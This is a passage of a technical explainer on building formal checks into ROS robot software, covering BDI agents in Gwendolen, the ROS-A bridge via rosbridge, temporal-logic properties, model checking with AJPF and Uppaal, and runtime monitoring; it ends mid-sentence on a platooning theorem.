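# Verifiable autonomous agents in the Robot Operating System (ROS): how formal checks are built into robot software and what they establish

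## What is ROS, and which parts of a robot's software can be checked?

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is open-source software through which a robot's separate programs exchange messages. Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues (2009), in *ROS*, describe it as a communications layer that runs on top of the computers' existing operating systems, so despite its name it is not an operating system in the usual sense. They designed it for large service robots at Stanford University and at Willow Garage, a robotics incubator. These robots needed code for everything from hardware drivers through perception to abstract reasoning, which was more than any one researcher could write. ROS 2, a redesigned successor, now accounts for most use.

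Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* gives a total of 984 million package downloads for the year, 85% more than in 2024, and lists 1,579 companies that use ROS. In October 2025, downloads came from about 1.3 million distinct internet addresses, and ROS 2 accounted for 91.2% of that month's downloads. These are rough figures from server logs that are missing most of July, and an address doesn't always correspond to one person. Users still downloaded 11.6 million ROS 1 packages in October, and several research tools for verifying robots run on ROS 1.

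Some robots that run ROS work where a wrong move can injure someone or damage an industrial plant. Researchers have therefore tried to add formal checks to ROS software, meaning checks against a requirement written in logic. How much a passed check establishes depends on which part of the software it covered.

### From a laser scan to a velocity command

Take a wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, programmed one in ROS 1: a Scout Mini, a four-wheel-drive vehicle from the company AgileX, with a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by laser. Each program in such a system is a node. Nodes send each other data by publishing messages on topics, which are named channels, and by subscribing to the topics they need. The main nodes of the inspection robot form this chain:

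| Node | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| pointcloud_to_laserscan | /velodyne_points (3D points from the LiDAR) | /scan (distances in a plane) |
| rf2o_laser_odometry | /scan | /odom (estimated motion) |
| map_server | a stored map | /map |
| amcl | /scan, /map, /initialpose | estimated position on the map |
| simple_navigation_goals | a list of destinations | /goal |
| move_base | /odom, /scan, /map, /goal | /cmd_vel (velocity commands) |

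The LiDAR produces a cloud of points, which the first node flattens into a single sweep of distances. The odometry node compares successive sweeps to estimate how far the robot has moved. Errors in that estimate add up, so amcl also matches the sweep against the stored map to estimate the robot's position. The planner, move_base, then finds a path to the goal around the obstacles and publishes a forward speed and a turning rate on /cmd_vel. The motor driver subscribes to /cmd_vel and turns the wheels to match.

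The code of move_base does not refer to the program that produces /scan, so developers can replace the LiDAR with a simulator without changing the planner. They can also record a topic by adding a subscriber, without disturbing the rest of the system. ROS enforces the type of each field in a message, such as integer, but has no automatic way to enforce what the value means. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page, angular velocity from a motion sensor is in radians per second, but a driver that fills the field with degrees per second passes every check the middleware makes.

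Topics suit data that flows continuously. Services suit requests with a single answer, such as a request for the current map. One node sends the request and another responds quickly, because the caller is usually waiting. Actions suit tasks that may take minutes and that the operator may want to cancel, such as driving to an inspection point. The client sends a goal, which the server accepts or rejects. The server sends feedback during the task and a result at the end, and the client can cancel at any time. In ROS 2, an action consists of two topics and three services. As Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) point out in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, this means that suppressing the feedback messages from outside hides the robot's progress from the client but does not stop the robot.

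### What changed between ROS 1 and ROS 2

In ROS 1, every node registers with a central program called the master. *ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) describes how nodes then connect. A publisher registers a topic together with its own network address. When a subscriber registers for the same topic, the master returns that address, and the subscriber contacts the publisher directly. Messages never pass through the master, but nodes need it to find each other, so it is a single point of failure. It is also a convenient place to intervene, because a program that intercepts the registrations can hand out its own address and so place itself between any two nodes. The paper's monitor, also called ROSRV, uses this method.

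ROS 2 has no master. It uses an existing communication standard, the Data Distribution Service (DDS), which is also used in military, spacecraft and financial systems (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, *Robot Operating System 2*, 2022). A node advertises its presence on the network when it starts and at intervals afterwards, and the nodes already running reply with the details needed to connect (ROS 2 documentation, *Discovery*). Having no master removes the single point of failure, but also the single point of interception, so a monitor for ROS 2 has to get the messages some other way.

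ROS 2 also lets the programmer choose quality-of-service settings for each publisher and subscriber. With "reliable" delivery, the middleware retries until a message arrives, whereas "best effort" delivery may lose messages. The predefined profile for sensor data uses best effort because getting recent readings promptly is usually more important than receiving every reading. The deadline setting specifies the longest expected gap between messages. If a subscriber requests stricter settings than the publisher offers, the two do not connect, whereas ROS 1 connected any pair with the same topic and message type.

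These settings can determine whether a monitor detects a violation. If /scan is published with best-effort delivery, a monitor may miss the scan in which the obstacle appeared. If the monitor requests reliable delivery from that topic, it receives no messages and so reports no violations. The ROS 2 documentation's *Quality of Service settings* page describes an event that ROS 2 raises for this mismatch, but the programmer has to write the code that reacts to it.

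### Why the whole stack resists proof

A proof that the inspection robot never hits a shelf would have to cover the drivers, the middleware, the room and every node in the table.

Quigley and colleagues deliberately specified ROS only at the level of messages, so that programmers could write nodes in the same system in different languages (C++, Python, Octave or LISP). A verifier built for one of these languages generally doesn't work on the others.

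The nodes also run concurrently, each at its own rate. Macenski and colleagues acknowledge that asynchronous messages make deterministic execution harder. If two nodes send ten messages each, a third can receive the twenty in 184,756 different orders, even when each sender's messages stay in sequence. Nodes can join and leave during a run, and in ROS 1 a new node replaces an existing one with the same name. Huang and colleagues judged such a system "hard or impossible to verify statically", that is, without running it.

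Other components have no precise definition of "correct". The localiser amcl uses a Monte Carlo method, which represents the robot's possible positions by random samples. Its code can be free of bugs and still place the robot half a metre from its actual position. Correctness is even harder to define for a neural network that recognises objects, because no line of the program states what a barrel looks like. Benjumea and colleagues accept that localisation errors and sensor noise will occasionally lead the planner to an unsafe motion, and they also leave the middleware unverified.

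Finally, *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) argues that nobody can model a robot's real-world environment precisely, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do there. Better models reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it.

Testing gives some assurance that robot software works. By Macenski and colleagues' count, the ROS 2 developers were running more than 32,000 automated tests on their own code by 2022. Formal methods are attractive because they can cover cases that nobody thought to test.

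### Checking the decisions and watching the messages

Researchers have mostly settled for checking parts of the stack rather than all of it. One such part is the program that makes the robot's high-level choices, such as going to the next inspection point, turning back or stopping. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call this program an agent and recommend keeping it separate from the continuous control beneath it. The controller deals with an enormous and possibly infinite range of positions and speeds, but the agent rarely needs exact sensor values. It works with alerts such as "too close", which are either present or absent, so a computer can go through the combinations one by one. Researchers usually choose a BDI agent, whose beliefs, desires and intentions are explicit data in the program.

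Dennis illustrates the method with a tiny agent that has two rules. If the agent believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. A belief here is just a symbol in the agent's memory. Each of the two symbols can be present or absent, which gives four possible situations. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program, checks all four and confirms that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Keeping the agent small helps because each additional yes-or-no symbol doubles the number of situations, and ten symbols give 1,024 combinations at a single step.

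This establishes that the agent never picks an option it believes to be unsafe, but not that its beliefs are true. If the LiDAR beam passes through a glass door, the robot can drive into the glass without any fault in the agent. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend limiting the check to choices partly by comparison with people, whom we regard as acting safely if they competently weigh the information they have. The comparison seems fair for assigning blame, but a plant operator who wants no collisions needs more than a check on the agent's choices.

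The other target is the message traffic. A monitor is an extra program that observes topics such as /scan and /cmd_vel and checks the messages against a written property. Paltrinieri and Ferrando distinguish online monitoring, during the run, from offline monitoring of a recording. Both are forms of runtime verification, which needs no access to the source code of amcl or move_base and so avoids most of the obstacles to proof. A monitor can check a velocity command of two metres per second in the same way whether a random sampler or a neural network produced it. Some monitors also block or replace messages that violate the property, which is called enforcement.

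The two approaches can be used together. *Combining model checking and runtime verification for safe robotics*, by Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, presents a framework in which developers use model checking to test the robot's reactive software systematically and runtime verification to check it while it runs.

Both lines of work had reached ROS by 2014. That year Huang and colleagues tried ROSRV on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle whose paintball gun could shoot the vehicle itself until they added a monitor. Adam, Larsen and colleagues addressed the same problem in *Towards Rule-Based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (2014) with a language for safety rules, which *Rule-based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (2016) integrates with ROS. On the agent side, Dennis described in *ROS-AIL Integration* (2014) a bridge that converts ROS messages into symbols for agents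 written in Gwendolen, a BDI language. She had to keep the bridge on a separate branch of the code, largely because ROS and the model checker required different build environments. A more general interface between Gwendolen agents and ROS followed in 2020.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Both kinds of check need an unambiguous requirement. These requirements are commonly written in linear temporal logic, which treats an execution as an endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … A plain statement such as "the commanded speed is zero" is true or false in a single state. Temporal operators turn such statements into claims about the sequence.

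- "Always p", written □p, holds at a state if p is true there and in every later state. For the robot: *always, the commanded speed is at most one metre per second.*
- "Eventually p", written ◇p, holds at a state if p is true there or in at least one later state. For the robot: *eventually, the robot reaches the inspection point.*

Each operator can define the other, since "eventually p" means the same as "it is not the case that always not p". They also nest. The formula

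□(too_close → ◇stopped)

requires that every time the robot is too close to something, it stops then or later. There is a trap in it. "Eventually" carries no deadline, so a robot that scrapes along a shelf for an hour and then stops has satisfied the formula. The requirement of Benjumea and colleagues is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. That needs something stricter, for instance □(too_close → stopped), where the stop belongs to the same state as the alert.

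Safety properties, such as the speed limit, require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, such as reaching the inspection point, require that something good eventually happens. A finite stretch of execution is enough to violate a safety property. Once the commanded speed reaches 1.2 metres per second, the robot has broken the limit, whatever it does afterwards. No finite stretch can violate the liveness property, because a robot that has sat in a corridor for three hours may still arrive. Adding a deadline of, say, ten minutes turns arrival into a safety property, because the robot has violated it if it has not arrived by then. Designers need both kinds because a robot that never moves obeys the speed limit but does not reach the inspection point.

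### All executions or one

Model checking determines whether M ⊨ φ, meaning that every execution of the model or program M satisfies the property φ. A monitor observes only one execution, from its initial state s₀ up to the present. It can report a broken speed limit as it happens and confirm that the robot has arrived, but it can't confirm that the robot will always obey the limit. No finite run can prove or disprove □(too_close → ◇stopped), which means that whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops. A model checker can determine whether this property holds for M if it completes its search.

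When researchers check an agent, M consists of the agent's program and a verification environment, which stands in for the robot and its surroundings and supplies the symbols. The real robot may therefore do something that no execution of M contains. The monitor checks only a single run, but it is a run of the real robot, with its actual sensor, network delays and any objects left on the floor.

Even so, the monitor's information about the floor comes from messages. On the inspection robot, the node that produces /scan takes the LiDAR points within a certain height range and flattens them into a plane, so a pipe that juts out above that range will not appear in /scan. A monitor that reads only /scan will then pass a run in which the robot drives into the pipe.

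## How is a verifiable agent connected to ROS?

A BDI agent works with symbols such as "too close", whereas ROS carries arrays of distances and velocity commands. Connecting them requires software that turns ROS messages into symbols and the agent's choices into ROS messages. The software's tasks depend on how the agent runs.

### The reasoning cycle

A BDI agent repeatedly collects the current percepts and updates its beliefs to match them. It then selects a plan to pursue one of its goals or respond to a recent change, and carries out the plan's next step.

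*Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) defines the loop exactly for Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification. The loop has six stages, A to F. In stage A the agent picks an intention, which is a goal or event together with the steps the agent still means to take. In stage B it collects the plans that apply, and in stage C it adopts one. In stage D it carries out a single step, such as an action, a change of belief or the adoption of a subgoal. In stages E and F it takes in new percepts and messages from other agents. If every intention is waiting for something, the agent goes straight from A to E.

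An intention is a stack. In Dennis's example, an agent that has to clean a room intends to go to the room and then vacuum it. If it believes the room is upstairs, another plan puts "go to the stairs" on top of the stack, with the vacuuming still underneath. Because the agent takes only one step per cycle, it can receive a new percept between any two steps of a long plan.

### A plan in Gwendolen

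The inspection robot could have the following plan, in the notation of Cardoso, Michaloski and colleagues, in *Agile Tasking of Robotic Systems with Explicit Autonomy*:

```
+!inspect(Point) : { ~B too_close }
    <- move_to(Point),
       *action_result(Result);
```

The trigger, `+!inspect(Point)`, occurs when the agent adopts a goal to inspect some point. Capitalized names are variables, so one plan works for every inspection point. The guard, in braces, allows the agent to use the plan only if it does not (`~`) believe (`B`) that it is too close to something. The steps come after the arrow. The agent sends the action `move_to` to the robot, and the asterisk makes the agent wait until it has a belief about the result.

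Some of Gwendolen's defaults matter a good deal on a robot. The agent checks the guard only when it selects the plan, so this plan will not stop the robot if an obstacle appears on the way. To stop it, the programmer has to write a second plan, triggered by the new belief `too_close`. Without it, the agent acquires the belief and carries on, because Gwendolen ignores a change of belief for which it finds no plan. A goal without an applicable plan instead raises a "problem goal" event, to which the program can respond. If several plans apply, the agent takes the first one in its library, so swapping two plans in the file can change what the robot does.

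### Why the separation makes decisions checkable

An exhaustive search can find mistakes such as a missing plan if the robot's decisions are in a small, separate program. *ROS-A*, a project page from the Autonomy and Verification research group, attributes the difficulty of verifying industrial robots to the amount of low-level code. A Gwendolen agent contains almost no such code. Cardoso, Michaloski and colleagues used one to run a simulated arm that fills trays with gears. The agent chooses `move(Location)`, other software looks up the coordinates of that location, and the arm's controller works out the trajectory.

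AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen, runs directly on the agent's program rather than on a separate model of it. By contrast, a component modelled in the verification language Dafny still has to be rewritten as a ROS node, which can introduce errors (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022, *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*).

Gwendolen can do without this step because the agent interacts with the world only through a Java object called its environment. Every environment must provide the same few methods, including one that executes an action and one that returns the current percepts. On the robot, the environment exchanges messages with ROS. During model checking, the verification environment replaces it, and the agent's plans stay the same. The check therefore does not cover the environment code used on the robot. If that code compared a distance in metres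 with a threshold in centimetres, the check would not detect the error.

### ROS-A: from a scan to a percept and back

ROS-A, which Rafael Cardoso, Angelo Ferrando, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher published in 2020, provides such an environment for ROS. It connects through rosbridge, a program that lets software outside ROS exchange messages with it as JSON, a text format. The text travels over a WebSocket, a network connection that stays open in both directions. If an agent of this kind ran the inspection robot, an obstacle would lead to the following steps:

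1. At start-up, the Java environment opens the WebSocket and asks rosbridge for the topic /scan.
2. rosbridge subscribes to /scan like any other node, writes each scan out as text and sends it to the environment.
3. The environment finds the smallest distance in the scan. If it is below a threshold, say half a metre, the environment adds the percept `too_close`, and otherwise it removes that percept.
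4. The agent picks up the percept in its next cycle and adopts the belief, which triggers the plan with the action `stop`.
5. The environment translates `stop` into a text message for rosbridge:

```
{"op": "publish", "topic": "/cmd_vel",
 "msg": {"linear": {"x": 0.0}, "angular": {"z": 0.0}}}
```

6. rosbridge converts the text into a ROS message and publishes it, and the motor driver stops the wheels.

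On this robot the last step isn't enough, because the planner, move_base, also publishes on /cmd_vel, and its next command would set the wheels turning again. The environment therefore also has to cancel the planner's goal. Model checking the agent would not detect it if this cancellation were missing.

*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of connection for a simulated Mars rover. The environment publishes each of the agent's actions to its associated topic. A movement action becomes speed messages for the wheels and ends with a stop.

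The agent's code contains no references to topics or JSON. Cardoso, Michaloski and colleagues count this as an advantage, along with being able to run the same agent with any version of ROS that has rosbridge. ROS Index lists a release of *rosbridge_suite* for ROS 2 Humble, last updated in August 2026.

ROS-A has been tried in two case studies. In one, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, patrols an area. In the other, several TurtleBots service a house and help each other if one fails. Both ran in 3D simulation. The RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for the nuclear industry, lists other uses of ROS-A in its third annual report, with the wheeled robots Jackal and Husky and with Curiosity, all also in 3D simulation. The case studies show that the connection works and that AJPF can check agents written for it, but not how fast the connection is. Yang and Holvoet (2022),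 in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, point out that nobody had compared ROS-A's performance with that of a conventional decision-making node.

### The 2014 bridge and its abstraction engine

ROS-AIL, the bridge Dennis described in 2014, ran the agent inside ROS as a node, without rosbridge. It used ROSJava, a Java version of the ROS libraries. When ROS started the node, a start-up method loaded the agent's program from a file. The same node handled messages in both directions.

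This avoids going through text, but it ties the agent to one release of ROS. To view the ROS classes in their editor, developers had to link several Java libraries by hand, and Dennis warned that the version numbers changed regularly. In her simple example, one agent published the word "hello" and another echoed it.

ROS-AIL also handled the translation differently. It used a variant of Gwendolen developed for autonomous space software, in which a separate component, the abstraction engine, mediates between the sensors and the agent. The engine and the agent communicate through a set of shared beliefs. In ROS-A, the translation is part of the Java environment, next to the connection code. The abstraction engine is one more component to maintain, but it keeps rules such as "less than half a metre is too close" separate, so engineers can find and test them more easily. That seems worth the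 extra maintenance, since the robot's safety depends on this rule.

### A bridge or a native node?

Yang and Holvoet object that rosbridge was designed to connect web applications to ROS and may slow the robot down if an agent uses it. They instead propose a decision-making node inside ROS. The node is based on GOAL, a language in which the agent derives its decisions logically rather than choosing from prewritten plans. They report no measurements of rosbridge, but later work does.

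Schott, in a 2025 master's thesis at the University of Würzburg, timed ROS 2 messages on a round trip between a university network and a private one. For messages of up to 1 kilobyte, rosbridge took 49 to 53 milliseconds longer than the bandwidth alone would require. The DDS Router, which forwards messages without turning them into text, took 38 to 43 milliseconds longer, so rosbridge was only about 10 milliseconds slower. At 250 kilobytes, the average round trip through rosbridge took about half a second, roughly twice as long as through the DDS Router. Schott attributes this difference to the conversion to and from JSON. In *ROS2 Connect* (Schott, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), rosbridge was the slowest of four options at every message size, although one of the four was the researchers' own product.

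These figures are probably too high for ROS-A, because Schott needed two copies of rosbridge with a relay between them, whereas an agent on the robot's own computer needs one copy and no internet connection. In a more direct comparison, developers moving a system from ROS 1 to ROS 2 found that a simple service call took about 10 milliseconds without rosbridge. With it, the call took a steady 40 milliseconds in ROS 1, but between 20 and 700 milliseconds in ROS 2, where the delay kept growing. They used rosbridge 1.3.1, and Humble now has 2.0.7, so the problem may be gone.

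A native node can also be slow. *Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023) reports a mean latency of 1.29 milliseconds for 1-kilobyte messages sent over Ethernet with CycloneDDS, a common DDS implementation, and 51.4 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. If the agent runs on a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi, the wireless link may affect latency more than the choice of bridge does.

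Whether such delays are acceptable depends on the decision. A robot moving at one metre per second covers 5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, which is the distance at which Benjumea and colleagues require the inspection robot to stop. The same delay doesn't matter when the agent is choosing the next inspection point. An agent behind rosbridge therefore looks fine for choosing goals but is a poor place for the only emergency stop. The agent's own reasoning time is less of a concern. In *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026), a BDI agent ran on a two-wheeled robot with limited hardware, and carrying out actions took up most of each cycle.

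Schott also found a fault that could matter more than speed. A program that subscribes through rosbridge to a topic with no publisher yet receives nothing, even after a publisher appears, until it cancels the subscription and subscribes again. An agent that starts before the LiDAR's nodes would then never receive `too_close`. Its guard `~B too_close` would always be true, so the robot would set off. To prevent this, the environment can add a percept such as `scan_received` only while scans are arriving, and the agent's plans can require that percept.

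### How coarse should the percepts be?

Yang and Holvoet say that the decision-making node has to process too much data if its decisions are too fine-grained, and has too little control over the robot if they are too coarse.

Coarse percepts keep the model checker's search small, but with a single distance threshold the agent can't slow down before it has to stop. Adding a percept `near` at two metres lets the agent distinguish three situations (clear, near and too close), which the model checker can still search easily.

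In the gear-sorting system, the Java environment turns all incoming data into percepts by default. A developer can add a filter to pass on only relevant data, but has to write it by hand for each application. Some percepts already contain a judgement. For example, the robot's server reports that a tray slot is open if it finds no gear close to the slot's position. If the server has a gear's position wrong, the agent may reasonably decide to put a second gear into a full slot.

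Sensor noise can also make the robot stop and start. If the distance hovers around half a metre, `too_close` appears and disappears from one scan to the next. Setting the percept at 0.5 metres and clearing it only at 0.6 prevents this. The extra rule belongs in the translation rather than in the agent.

### Who handles a failed action?

After publishing a command, the agent needs feedback to know whether the robot carried it out. In the gear-sorting system, the server monitors each command and reports whether it succeeded, which the agent receives as the belief `action_result(true)` or `action_result(false)`. The plan waits for this result, but the wait suspends only that plan's intention, so the agent can still react to other events. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) notes that Gwendolen supports actions that take time only through this kind of waiting.

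When an action fails, the agent runs another plan. The simplest plan retries the action until it succeeds, which is reasonable for a gripper that missed a gear but not for a robot pushing against a locked door. Cardoso, Michaloski and colleagues contrast these prewritten recovery plans with ROSPlan, which connects an automated planner to ROS and calls the planner again after a failure. They argue that prewritten plans save time, if the plans are correct. Prewritten plans also suit verification because the model checker can explore them in advance. A planner that adds or changes plans during the run can produce plans that violate a property the original program satisfied.

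*Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, addresses persistent failures, such as those caused by a worn-out part. The agents keep explicit descriptions of what each action should do and adapt when an action no longer does it.

If the WebSocket connection drops before `action_result` arrives, the agent will wait indefinitely. The environment is the best place to set a time limit, after which it reports a failure itself. It also has to delete old results, because a leftover `action_result(true)` would end the next wait immediately.

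### Does an agent language do better than Python?

ROS programmers usually write such decision logic in Python or C++, so a BDI language must offer some advantage to be worth learning. In 2025 researchers extended an interface between ROS and Jason, another BDI language, and compared it with a Python program for the same job. The first experiment tested navigation by a single robot, and the second tested several robots dividing tasks by auction. The researchers decided that these experiments were not enough to draw conclusions about fault tolerance, so they added more robots and simulated the failure of a navigation agent. The Jason system detected the failure by itself, withdrew the affected tasks and redistributed the goals among the remaining agents.

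The comparison covers responsiveness, robustness and scalability. It doesn't test the main argument for Gwendolen, which is that a model checker can examine the agent's decisions. A careful programmer could presumably write the same recovery in Python.

*An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery* notes that most evidence about BDI agents on robots still comes from simulation. The paper's own robot, Hermes, is an exception. It is a physical machine programmed in Jason to navigate the tunnels under Carleton University in Canada.

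## How can the agent's decisions be checked before the robot runs?

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), the model checker for Gwendolen, runs the agent's own program on every combination of inputs the developer allows. AJPF is slow, so some researchers translate the agent's rules into a model for a faster checker. Others generate the controller directly from the requirement, which leaves no hand-written decision program to check.

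### Running every execution of the real program

AJPF extends Java PathFinder (JPF), a Java virtual machine that can explore alternative executions of a program. Wherever the program could continue in more than one way, JPF saves the state, follows one continuation, then returns to the saved state and follows the next. The interpreter for Gwendolen is a Java program, so running it on JPF takes the agent through all its possible executions, as Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) explain in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. JPF also recognises states it has already visited and doesn't explore them again, which *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) calls state matching. Without state matching, the search would never end for a robot that patrols forever.

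Most of the branching comes from the verification environment, the Java class that replaces the robot. When the agent requests its percepts, this class picks a set at random. JPF branches on that choice and explores every possible set, whereas a simulation would follow only one. If there are several agents, JPF also branches on which one runs next.

Developers write the property in linear temporal logic with five extra operators, which refer to the agent's own data:

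- **B** p: the agent believes p.
- **G** p: the agent has the goal p.
- **I** p: the agent intends p, meaning that it has the goal and has selected a plan for it.
- **A** p: the last action that changed the environment was the agent's action p.
- **P** p: p is true in the environment.

Cardoso and colleagues verified properties of this kind for the agent on their simulated Curiosity rover, for example:

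□(**A** move_to_waypoint(C) → ◇**B** at(C))

The check establishes that whenever the agent sends the rover to waypoint C, the agent eventually believes the rover is there. This belief can come only from the verification environment or the agent's own plans, so the check doesn't involve the rover's wheels or the terrain. The formulas can't contain variables, so each waypoint needed a separate formula.

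AJPF turns the property into an automaton, a machine made of states and transitions, that recognises executions violating the property. It runs this automaton in step with the agent. If AJPF finds a violation, it returns the whole execution as a counterexample, so the developer can see which percepts led to the wrong decision. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that this check happens before deployment and doesn't slow the agent down on the robot.

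### An agent small enough to check by hand

Suppose the inspection robot is driving to a point, and its agent has two yes-or-no percepts, `too_close` and `low_battery`. It has two plans:

```
+too_close   : { True } <- stop;
+low_battery : { ~B too_close } <- go_to_dock;
```

The agent stops the robot when it comes to believe that the robot is too close to something. When the battery runs low, the agent sends the robot to the charging dock, unless the robot is too close to something. The property to check is that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close, it eventually stops the robot: □(**B** too_close → ◇**A** stop).

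Let the verification environment supply any combination of the two percepts while the robot is driving. To keep the list short, it then holds that combination for the rest of the run. This gives seven states:

| State | Beliefs | Last action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | drive | 0, 1, 3 or 5 |
| 1 | low_battery | drive | 2 |
| 2 | low_battery | go_to_dock | 2 |
| 3 | too_close | drive | 4 |
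| 4 | too_close | stop | 4 |
| 5 | both | drive | 6 |
| 6 | both | stop | 6 |

The agent believes `too_close` in states 3 to 6. State 3 leads to state 4 and state 5 leads to state 6. The last action in states 4 and 6 is `stop`, so the property holds. AJPF would count more states for the same agent because it also records the agent's intentions.

The stricter property □(**B** too_close → **A** stop) fails. In states 3 and 5 the agent believes too_close but hasn't acted on it yet, because Gwendolen takes in percepts at one stage of its cycle and carries out actions at another. A developer who wants the robot to stop "immediately" has to specify how many reasoning steps can pass between the belief and the action.

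If the first plan is deleted, the agent has no plan for the belief `too_close` when it acquires it in state 3. Gwendolen, as Dennis defines it, ignores an event that has no plan, so the robot stays in state 3 and keeps driving. The counterexample is the execution 0, 3, 3, 3, and so on. The robot also fails to stop in state 5. The agent has a plan for the low battery, but the plan's guard rules it out while the robot is too close, so the robot doesn't go to the dock either.

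Real agents have gaps like this. Dennis and colleagues checked a satellite agent that had already been tested in simulation and on physical hardware. They had to add plans for cases where information changed quickly, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes another bug in a satellite agent, which could try to move to two places at once if a request for a new position arrived during a repair.

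### Vacuous truth

Removing `too_close` from the verification environment as well, with the first plan still deleted, leaves only states 0, 1 and 2. The property now passes, although this agent can never stop the robot.

"If p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so the formula □(**B** too_close → ◇**A** stop) holds in every execution in which the agent never believes that it is too close. A property that holds only because its condition never arises is vacuously true. To guard against this, a developer can also check □¬**B** too_close, which should fail. If it passes, the environment never supplies the percept, and the pass for the original property doesn't show that the agent would stop when too close.

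Dennis and colleagues faced this problem with a robot that searches rubble for survivors. The robot's belief that it sees a human can come only from its sensors, so without a model of the percepts, AJPF could have checked only the runs in which the robot sees nobody. They therefore made the environment randomly report either a human or no human at every request.

Some properties are vacuously true in some runs but not others. For the satellite, the researchers verified that if planning succeeds and the satellite carries out its plans successfully, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. A run in which planning fails satisfies this formula whatever the agent does. They preferred to state the assumption of success in the formula, where readers can see it, rather than build it into the environment's code. That seems right, since few people who rely on a result will read the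 Java code behind it.

### Which inputs should the environment supply?

Dennis and colleagues found the satellite agent's possible percepts by reading the code of its abstraction engine, the component that turns sensor data into beliefs. Checking every combination of percepts would have taken too long, so they limited each check to a few and published tables of the ones they used. The tables show, for example, that one result covers a failure of the x thruster but not of the y or z thruster.

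They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so they let the percepts change only when the agent acted. On a ROS robot, a new scan can arrive between two reasoning steps, and this kind of check misses some of those cases.

An environment can also supply combinations of inputs that should never occur. The same researchers checked a car's cruise-control agent with inputs that included a driver braking and accelerating at once. A safety property that holds for all these inputs also holds for the realistic ones, but the extra inputs add states to check and can cause false alarms. Braking and accelerating at once may even be a realistic input, because a broken sensor could report that both pedals are pressed.

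The results concern beliefs, but with further assumptions they can lead to a conclusion about the world. AJPF established that the rescue robot, if it never sees a human, eventually believes that it has visited every square of its search grid. Dennis and colleagues then added three assumptions:

- The robot believes that it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot is always in the square where it believes it is.
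- The human does not move.

An automatic theorem prover used these three assumptions to prove that the robot eventually finds the human on a three-by-three grid. The proof fails without the third assumption, that the human stays still, because a human who moves might never be in the same square as the robot. Model checking provides no evidence for any of the three assumptions. Engineers have to get that evidence by testing the sensors and motors, and in a real disaster nobody can guarantee that a survivor will stay still.

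### States and hours

Dennis and colleagues ran their checks on a dual-core laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. The properties differ from row to row, so the comparison is rough:

| What they checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster can fail | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
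| Leader of four satellites, one formation | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites, change of formation | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

This rapid growth is called state explosion. Long formulas make it worse, because AJPF combines the agent's states with those of the automaton for the property. When the researchers tried to state their repair assumptions for all three thrusters, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. Checking time also depends on how much reasoning the agent must do in each state, not just on the number of states. Another check of the leader, for example, had 1,563 states and took less than 11 minutes.

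A newer computer would be faster, but much of the delay comes from the method itself. At every step, AJPF executes the interpreter's Java code on a virtual machine that is itself slow. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which AJPF needed 9 hours to verify a property that SPIN, a widely used model checker, verified in 65 seconds, about 500 times faster.

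AJPF also does not handle probabilities. Dennis and colleagues would have liked to attach them to their results, such as showing that an agent avoids states it believes to be bad in 97% of cases, provided that its sensors and its actions are each 98% reliable. AJPF has no clock either, so it can verify that a robot eventually stops, but not that it stops within two seconds.

### Adding time: a platoon of vehicles

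Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) had to check both decisions and deadlines in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*. In a platoon, a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. A Gwendolen agent in each vehicle handles joining and leaving. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen spot to open a gap, then sends its agreement to the joining vehicle. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane, the automatic speed control closes the distance, and the automatic steering takes over once the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away.

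One property verified with AJPF was that if a vehicle never believes the platoon leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. Checking a single agent took around 12 hours, so checking the whole platoon was not feasible.

The researchers checked the deadlines with Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks whose transitions can depend on how much time has passed. They modelled a leader and three other vehicles by hand, using durations from engineers, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. Uppaal verified each property in less than 3 seconds. A vehicle that completes the joining procedure takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and one that leaves takes between 30 and 50.

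Since each tool covers only part of the system, Kamali and colleagues proved a theorem that combines the results. Write V for a vehicle with its controls, A for its agent, Comms for the communication between vehicles, and ∥ for components that run together. For two vehicles, it has three premises:

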